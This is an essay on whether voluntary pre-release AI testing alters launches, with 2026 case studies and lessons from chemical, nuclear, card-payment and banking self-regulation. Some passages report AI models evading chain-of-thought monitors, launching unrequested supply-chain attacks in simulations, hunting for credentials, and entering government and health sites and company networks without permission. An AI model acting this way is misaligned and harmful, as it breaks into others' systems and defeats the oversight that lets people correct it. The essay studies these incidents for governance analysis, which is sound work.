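| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | It warns that it can't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter controls |
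| 28 August | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical and declares the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It starts the rollout with a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers to follow within days |
| 9 September | It revises the safety report to stress the limits of its alignment tests |
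| 28 September | The UK AI Security Institute reports on Astra's unrequested attacks in simulations |

The training pause followed an incident, but the restrictions on the release itself more plausibly came from OpenAI's written policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the designation. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but it may have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra also did well on that test, and used two zero-days in the process. In a separate expert-led assessment, it attacked a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

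OpenAI responded by training Astra to refuse more requests. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work. Both measures changed the product, and OpenAI expected them to inconvenience legitimate users.

The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI never published the release date it had originally planned. OpenAI says it delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing. Twenty-seven days passed between the warning and the first rollout, but the delay could have been shorter or longer. OpenAI put Astra in its most dangerous category and cleared it for release in the same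 post.

### What each tester of Astra could have changed

OpenAI's own staff could retrain the model, add filters, restrict the customers or wait, and they did some of each. But OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra despite an unwelcome result. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously, but it defended the release by arguing that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often in the first place.

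Irregular, an outside tester brought in by OpenAI, could influence the classification. It set the model tasks against current, off-the-shelf software with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the elite ones. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited the elite results. To its credit, OpenAI adopted the label anyway, so the model's failures in Irregular's tests did not decide the classification.

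The US government could have asked for a smaller first group of customers, as it had with GPT-5.6, or for a later release date. The findings of its review remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute also had Astra before release, according to a letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. With its cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. If OpenAI had this result before 3 September, it could have retrained the model or restricted long unsupervised tasks. The institute published its report on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release.

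The institute's test did not visibly change the release, though OpenAI may well have had the finding in time to act on it. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, describes the institute's simulation alongside the results in OpenAI's system card, which suggests that the finding reached OpenAI early. If so, the company decided the result was tolerable, perhaps because its monitors run in the version customers use; otherwise, the test came too late for the launch.

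The institute's result was still valuable because it contradicted OpenAI's. OpenAI had built a trap modelled on the Hugging Face attack to find out whether a model stuck on a hard hacking task would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In the institute's simulations, however, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol. A model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehaviour and still engage in another. OpenAI's figures from simulated office work are also mixed. Socket points out that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, but searched for login credentials more often.

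On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It didn't say what prompted the edit. Outside criticism is a plausible cause. If so, the documented effect of outside scrutiny on Astra's launch is an improvement in the system card's wording.

### A launch without the British test

US officials' actions later in September provided some evidence of whether the British test mattered to developers. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly, citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official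 confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The request supports the still-unconfirmed suspicion that the US government was also the reason the British test of Claude Mythos 5.1 is missing.

The launches went ahead anyway, so the companies evidently don't treat the British test as a condition of release. They may have thought these models less worrying than Astra, in which case an extra test would have mattered less. Officials restricted the testing but not the release, which is the reverse of the usual worry about political pressure.

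### GPT-6.1 Astra, Muse and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

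This is the best example from 2026 of an internal test stopping a release. OpenAI had planned the release for a particular month and named a specific defect, and the Wall Street Journal reported the story before the company confirmed it, which makes a publicity exercise less likely. But other causes were at work, because recent events had given OpenAI strong reasons to be strict about a borderline model. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. In the same week, Australian officials revealed that one of its agents had breached a health data portal in June, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. OpenAI's president was also due at the White House the next day.

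The UK institute published its findings on Astra on the same Monday, but it had tested the earlier model, and OpenAI credited its own researchers. The institute's findings may have made those researchers more cautious, though nobody has said so.

The evidence for Meta's delay of its Muse model is thinner. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg described the delay as a response to safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was also implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, and Meta delaying its own model without being told to was a convenient example for that argument. Muse's own breach during a test that summer may have contributed more to the delay than any policy did.

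On 30 September, Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Google had disclosed break-ins by its own models twelve days earlier and had signed the White House accord the day before. The public can't tell how much the disclosure, the accord and the stated safety concerns each influenced the decision, though neither event proves that the concerns were a pretext.

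By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all begun reserving their strongest hacking functions for selected customers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra's restrictions with Anthropic's Project Glasswing and with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a Google model that has looser cyber limits and is available only to vetted defenders. The three competitors made this change without a common rule, and it is larger than any single delay. Their own tests gave them the reason to restrict access, but they can also sell the restricted products.

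### Anthropic's delays in November

The most detailed case from the last months of 2026 involved three decisions, all of which Dario Amodei described in his essay of 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats them as a single decision.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that it thought more capable models require. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

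Anthropic says it paused releases after tests found its filters inadequate. If that account is accurate, the pause is good evidence that safeguard testing can delay launches. However, Amodei did not name the delayed models in the passage that CyberScoop quotes, so outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic had also continued to release other models that autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

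The training delay has been described in much more detail but has less to do with testing. Amodei called it proactive and said no security incident had caused it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and that smaller internal research would continue. Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. METR and others now have evaluators inside the company, so they could at least confirm independently when training starts.

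Amodei calls such delays costly, but investors seem to have disagreed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The company had been on the stock market for only eleven days, and one day's share price is weak evidence, but the rise illustrates that commercial pressure can favour a delay. Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and voters had shown their hostility to AI at the midterm elections that month. A developer might reasonably expect to gain from a reputation for restraint, whatever its tests found.

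### How strong is each case?

| Case | What changed | Stated cause | Evidence that testing or policy made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | No general release | The model's hacking ability | Fairly good for internal tests; Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Suspended soon after launch; new filter | Export controls after Amazon's report | None for a voluntary commitment; the government compelled it |
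| GPT-6 Astra, August to September | Delay of unknown length; limited cyber functions | The Critical threshold | Good for OpenAI's policy; no visible effect from outside tests |
| Muse, by September | Delay | Safety and security concerns | Weak; it rests on the chief executive's account |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Planned October release shelved | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Good for internal tests, with incidents and politics close by |
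| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Withheld from the public at first | Safety concerns | Weak; several causes coincide |
| Unnamed Anthropic models, autumn | General release paused | Misuse filters below standard | Fair for internal safeguard tests; nobody outside has confirmed it |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Early training moved to January | More time for safety work | None for testing; Anthropic cites no test result |

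Internal tests and company policy appear to have affected what is released. OpenAI had a threshold, found that Astra crossed it and limited the product, roughly as it had promised. There is no clear case of an outside pre-deployment test changing a release. The comparison is somewhat biased against outside tests, because developers can announce their own findings, while outside testers usually need permission.

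### What the record leaves out

Careful developers are more likely to sign up, and this can make a useless scheme look effective. Suppose four of ten developers are careful and hold back 20% of their models, whether or not they have signed anything, while the other six never hold back a model. If only the careful four join a testing scheme, its members will hold back 20% of their models and outsiders none, even though the scheme has changed nothing.

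It is just as easy to overlook an effect that a commitment did have. A developer that expects a government test in May may start work on its filters in February, find a fault in March and launch on the planned day. The commitment has worked as intended, but the public sees an ordinary launch. Counting delays would miss this success and reward a developer that left the same work too late and had to postpone its launch.

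Comparing members with outsiders can also understate the effect if members influence outsiders, as Amodei believes they do. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote, and Amodei has a company to promote, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. If it works, one developer's commitment may improve a release by another that never signed.

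The public may not learn of failures either. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. For those four months, a count of publicly known incidents would have missed this one and made Google look careful.

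A tester could settle many of these questions by publishing what it found, when it told the developer and what the developer then changed. The American centre is well placed to do this, but it is becoming less open. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In early November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the centre persuades a developer to delay a model this winter, the public will probably learn of it only if the developer or the White House chooses to disclose it.

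## What happened when other industries relied on voluntary sign-up?

The record of voluntary AI testing is short and much of it is secret, but other industries have run voluntary safety schemes for decades. In the chemical industry, researchers compared companies that signed up with companies that didn't and found that the members cut their pollution no faster. The nuclear industry's scheme has a much better reputation. It is also backed by a regulator that can close a plant and an insurer that might well drop a company that left.

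### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

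The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

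To find out whether the scheme worked, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database where factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. The scheme grew from 130 member companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, which let them compare a large paint factory with other large paint factories rather than with a small fertiliser plant.

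The companies that joined were dirtier, on average, than similar companies that stayed out, and they then reduced their relative emissions more slowly. The slower reduction is less certain, because it lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That check is also weak evidence, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study therefore found no sign that membership helped, but it doesn't prove that membership did harm.

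Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement, and only the comparison with non-members suggests that the scheme wasn't the reason. The association, the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures without that comparison, such as the 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 reported in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

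King and Lenox suggest that dirty chemical companies had a good reason to join, because membership could act as a "smoke screen" that made them look like everyone else. Among AI developers, the more obvious worry is that careful companies will sign up and make a useless scheme look effective, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that careless ones may also sign up to look like the careful ones.

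The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. With a different statistical method they also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had. This assumption is debatable because managers who expect an inspector may run a safer plant in general.

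This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI scheme should work best against failures that hurt the developer or its customers, such as an agent that deletes a client's files. It would do less to stop criminals from using a model to attack strangers, and that threat is the main reason for testing offensive cyber capability.

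### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association required members to be certified by accredited outside auditors, who visited both headquarters and plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

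Companies had to show the auditors that they had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but they didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions, according to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

Six AI companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors have a similar job. If they mostly confirm that a monitoring team and a written procedure exist, the chemical industry's experience suggests that little will change. Running the model on a cyber range would be closer to measuring a chemical plant's emissions, because it would test what the model can do.

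Certificates can help an industry even if they don't change its conduct. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after chemical companies set up their self-regulatory body, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. The public may have been right to be reassured, since accidents fell. But membership might have reassured people regardless of what the members did, and a standards body for AI could have the same effect.

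A defender of voluntary AI testing could fairly reply that Responsible Care was harder to supervise, because it had far more members, they made many different products, and it had no inspectors in its first years. A few frontier developers taking a common cyber test would be much easier to watch. But King and Lenox could detect the problem only because the law made factories report their emissions to a public database. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish how often people misuse their models, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for longer.

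### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect themselves. Their motive was that a bad accident at any plant could end the business for everyone. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, describes this shared risk. One nuclear executive said "we sink or swim together" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

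The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a presidential commission, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its paper *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes INPO's inspections. A team of about 20 visits each site every two years. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection. Each inspection takes five to six weeks, including preparation, a two-week visit, and writing and reviewing the report. INPO pays about what the industry pays, so it can hire people who understand a plant as well as its operators do.

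The team gives the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and reveals the grade of every site. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The public never sees the grades. This secrecy probably makes staff more willing to talk to inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the grades are fair.

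The nuclear industry's mutual insurer can see INPO's grades and charges well-rated sites lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending its cover. No company had tried to leave by the time the commission reported. By law, every American nuclear operator must also contribute to the costs after a major accident, which gives each a direct financial interest in the others' safety, as Reddy explains in an article on insurance for AI.

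Peer pressure alone failed at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant where employees slept on the job. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, and the institute followed up with letters and meetings, but it took an order from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to shut the plant down in 1987. King and Lenox quote a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". After the shutdown, INPO criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs, and from then on no chief executive could treat INPO's complaints as mere advice.

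It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, and American plants have had no accident like Three Mile Island. But every company joined, so researchers have no outsiders to compare with the members, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. The companies also had a commercial reason to improve. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC also failed to catch a deep hole that leaking acid had eaten in the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002.

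INPO has the better reputation of the two schemes but the weaker statistical evidence. Still, the account of how it gets companies to act is detailed and convincing. At Peach Bottom, a voluntary body identified a danger and the managers who ignored it faced consequences, and nobody can yet find a similar case for AI.

### Could AI developers copy INPO?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper that draws on aviation and nuclear power, argues that voluntary initiatives can make good use of AI companies' expertise. INPO's reliance on borrowed staff supports this. In January 2026, it had 300 employees and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

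Borrowing staff is much harder when companies compete. In the 1980s most electricity companies had local monopolies and could show a neighbour how they ran a reactor without losing customers. If an AI developer lent an inspector to a standards body, its employee would be examining a competitor's unreleased model. INPO survived when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so such a scheme can survive competition, but INPO's practices were already well established by then.

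AI also changes faster than nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspection every two years is frequent enough. An INPO-style inspection of five to six weeks would take up most of the seven weeks that a leading AI model typically remains the top model. Continuous inspection of the developer, which embedded evaluators might carry out, would suit AI better than a nuclear-style inspection of each release.

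The Deepwater Horizon commission had similar doubts about copying INPO in the oil industry, where companies guard their technology and worry about antitrust law. It insisted that any new safety body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying organisation. The institute's safety standards had fallen to what one insider called the "lowest common denominator". Later in 2011 the industry set up its safety centre inside the institute anyway. SAFA's planners could avoid the same problem by keeping SAFA out of any lobbying.

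Even INPO is struggling to attract newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these companies have never run a plant, so they haven't seen how INPO could save them money. A new AI developer could easily be as reluctant to join a testing body designed by its largest competitors.

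### Payment cards

No federal law makes an American shop follow the payment-card industry's security standard, but a shop that wants to accept cards has little choice. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies issued the first common version in 2004, and they enforce it through contracts with banks. If a shop breaks the rules, the card company can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop and can eventually stop it from taking cards. So a shop will usually sign up even if its owner thinks the rules are a waste of time.

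Passing a compliance assessment has not reliably kept attackers out. Large retailers need a formal assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Target, a large American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers. Heartland, a company that processes card payments, had also passed before thieves broke into its systems in 2008. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and maintained that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. On that view, no breach can count as evidence against the standard, and customers can learn very little from a certificate before a breach happens.

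Contracts can produce near-universal sign-up without a law, which is encouraging for AI. But card companies can enforce their rules because shops depend on them and do not compete with them, and no company has that position over AI developers. Cloud companies that rent out computing power come closest, but Google and Microsoft also develop frontier models, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. Banks and card companies also have a reason to enforce the standard because they lose money to card fraud, while a cloud company loses much less when a customer's model helps someone attack a hospital.

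### When a few large firms failed anyway

A voluntary scheme can fail even when it has only a few members and a disaster would hurt them all. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme for the biggest American investment banks, which left much of the risk assessment to the banks themselves. Bear Stearns and others then failed to work out what a sharp fall in house prices would do to their mortgage investments. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", as the Deepwater Horizon commission recounts. One of his complaints was that banks could leave whenever they liked.

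### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Five conditions recur in these cases. The last column gives the position of AI in early December 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | Payment cards | Investment banks, 2004–2008 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No; 130 to 160 members | Yes; 26 companies in 2010 | No; a vast number of shops | Yes | Mostly met, if open-weight and Chinese developers don't count |
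| One firm's failure hurts the others | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation and shared costs | Only a little | Yes | Partly met |
| Inspectors who understand the work | No; self-assessment | Yes | Mainly for large retailers | Weak | Partly met; they exist, but developers control access |
| A penalty for leaving | Weak; loss of association membership | Yes; probable loss of insurance | Yes; the shop can't take cards | No | Lacking |
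| A regulator in reserve | Yes, but with no formal role in the scheme | Yes | Contracts do most of the work | Weak; the law had a gap | Partly met; officials have power but no settled rules |

Four cases can't show which condition matters most. But the banks were few and shared a fear, and their scheme still failed, while the card companies got vast numbers of shops to sign up without either condition. A penalty for leaving therefore seems better at keeping members in than small numbers or a shared fear. The penalty doesn't guarantee good work, as Target's certificate shows, so inspectors also have to check results. King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion and recommended penalties from "informed outsiders". Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* adds that successful programmes usually have impartial evaluation and some outside threat to discipline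 their members.

AI developers share some of the damage when one of them fails. OpenAI, for example, had to limit a launch after the June order against Anthropic. But an AI company can also gain from a competitor's trouble. When Anthropic's best models went off the market, customers could switch to another supplier the same day. After the Three Mile Island accident, no electricity company could win customers by pointing to the safety of its own reactors.

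The expertise to inspect AI developers also exists, at METR, the British and American government institutes and a few private firms. Unlike NRC inspectors, who can enter a plant without the owner's permission, these groups depend on developers for access, as the British institute's missing tests in September showed.

At present, a developer that leaves a voluntary testing scheme would lose little apart from goodwill. No insurer seems to require membership of a testing body.

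The June order shows that the government has some power to intervene in AI, but there is no known connection between a failed test and official action. A nuclear operator knows that INPO will tell the NRC about a serious problem and that the NRC can then close the plant. An AI developer can't be sure that a bad test result will have consequences or that a good one will protect it.

A voluntary scheme can also weaken the regulator it depends on. In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved changes that would cut its direct inspection hours by 38%, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), and its chairman cited the industry's high level of safety. The federal environmental agency stepped back from regulating coal ash, the toxic waste of coal-fired power stations, and electricity companies relied on a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in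 Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

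## What would hold a developer to a test it has signed up for?

A voluntary testing scheme can fail because a developer never joins, the test is too weak to find anything, or the developer ignores the result. Possible remedies range from publishing participants' names to letting a government block a release, but most address only one or two of these failures. As of early December 2026, no American law required a developer to run any particular test of hacking ability before release. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring one, and two of the three main bills in Congress would go further.

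### Publishing names and results

The easiest remedy is a public list of which developers submitted which models, when, and what the testers found. A developer that releases a model after a bad result then has to explain itself to customers and reporters, and anyone can see which developers never took part. Publication does not fix a weak test, and it could make the problem worse, because a developer that has to publish its score has a reason to choose an easy test. It may also make the developer's staff less candid with testers.

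Three American states have chosen roughly this approach. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer has to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. In Illinois it also has to publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially changed model, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing such frameworks.

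These state laws make a developer's promises enforceable, but the developer still writes them, so the laws require a cyber test before release only if the developer's own framework does. A developer whose framework requires ten attempts at a cyber range before every release has to make them, while one whose framework requires only "appropriate testing" has to do very little. A developer can also remove the ten-attempt requirement before a launch for which it would be inconvenient, though it may have to explain the change.

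An international version is weaker still. On 9 November 2026 several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a declaration organised by the French president. The developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to shut their models off. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory is to hold the results that aren't sensitive. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. The exception for sensitive results could also keep most of the results that matter here out of the directory, since a developer would call a finding that its model can break into company networks sensitive.

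### Independent audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. From 1 January 2028, those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification.

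An audit makes it harder for a developer to quietly break its own rules. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed those rules, so a developer that faithfully carries out a weak test should pass. The audit is also annual, and a leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks, so the audit could come several releases too late. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than a day's revenue, so a developer in a hurry might accept the penalty rather than delay a release.

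The Illinois law covers risks that most tests before a public release miss: those from developers' internal use of frontier models. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of these risks, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could die or be seriously injured.

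California has worked on the supply of auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which will need to show that they have suitable expertise and credible methods, according to Sen. McNerney's office. The state has until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin, to certify them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The two laws could help with weak testing by making good auditors easier to identify, which would leave developers with less excuse for choosing bad ones.

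It is harder to pay for an audit without compromising the auditor's independence. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to a news item that Sen. McNerney's office reposted as *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits free, and METR used them to run a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. The amount is trivial for OpenAI, but an outside group that needs its subject's money and model to read the evidence is less independent than it looks, even if its staff are honest.

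### Contracts and procurement

A large customer could refuse to buy a model that nobody outside the developer has tested. Suppose a bank's contract names the tester, sets the number of attempts and lets the bank suspend payment if the developer releases an update without a new test. Those terms would fix all three failures for that one contract. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises companies to start discussing safety testing with their AI vendors now, because proposed laws are likely to shape future contracts.

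But the bank cares mainly about its own security. It has good reason to demand evidence that an AI agent won't go beyond its instructions and get into the payments system, but much less reason to pay for evidence that criminals can't use the same model against a hospital. Private contracts should therefore work better for testing whether models stay within their instructions than for testing how useful they are to attackers. A developer that gives its weights away may have no paying customer to hold it to any test.

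A government has more reason than other buyers to hold a developer to the test, because it also has to worry about cyberattacks on hospitals. But an agency that sets strict terms may have to do without the best model if the developer declines them.

Developers could also bind one another by contract. Each member of a standards body might deposit $50 million, which it would lose if it skipped a test or released a model before the result came in. A member can escape an ordinary membership fine by leaving the body, but it could not escape this penalty that way. However, no developer has to sign such a contract, and the published accounts of SAFA mention no deposit. An agreement among competitors to wait for results would also need antitrust advice.

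### Insurance and liability

If developers had to pay for the damage their models cause, they would have a reason to test well and act on the results without being told how. But it is hard to make them pay when victims can't prove which model the attackers used. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $2 billion disaster by one percentage point, which adds $20 million in expected damage. If victims have a one-in-ten chance of proving which model was used, the developer can expect to pay only $2 million. A developer that would gain $5 million by launching a month earlier would skip the test, even though the expected damage is four times that gain.

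Liability works best when the model's owner is easy to identify, as when a developer's own agent breaks into someone's servers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill is much better suited to the summer's escapes from test environments than to cases where a criminal gets past a filter.

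An insurer that charged tested developers less would have its own money at stake, so it would be less likely to accept a weak test. But insurers need a history of losses to set a price, and frontier AI has hardly any. Insurers also dislike risks that can produce many claims at once, and one model could cause thousands of break-ins in the same week.

In its markup of OpenAI's June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the backstop that would give the other obligations consequences, but objects that the blueprint states it as a single principle without a workable standard. That objection seems right, because "Developers should be liable for severe harm" leaves a court to decide how much testing was enough, probably years after the release.

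### A legal duty to be tested

A law can fully fix the first failure for the companies it covers, because it makes joining mandatory. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

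These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a routine business expense than the Illinois penalties.

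The EU AI Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. The code lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess, and they generally have to report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. The Act doesn't prescribe a cyber range or any other particular test, and developers don't need approval before they release a model.

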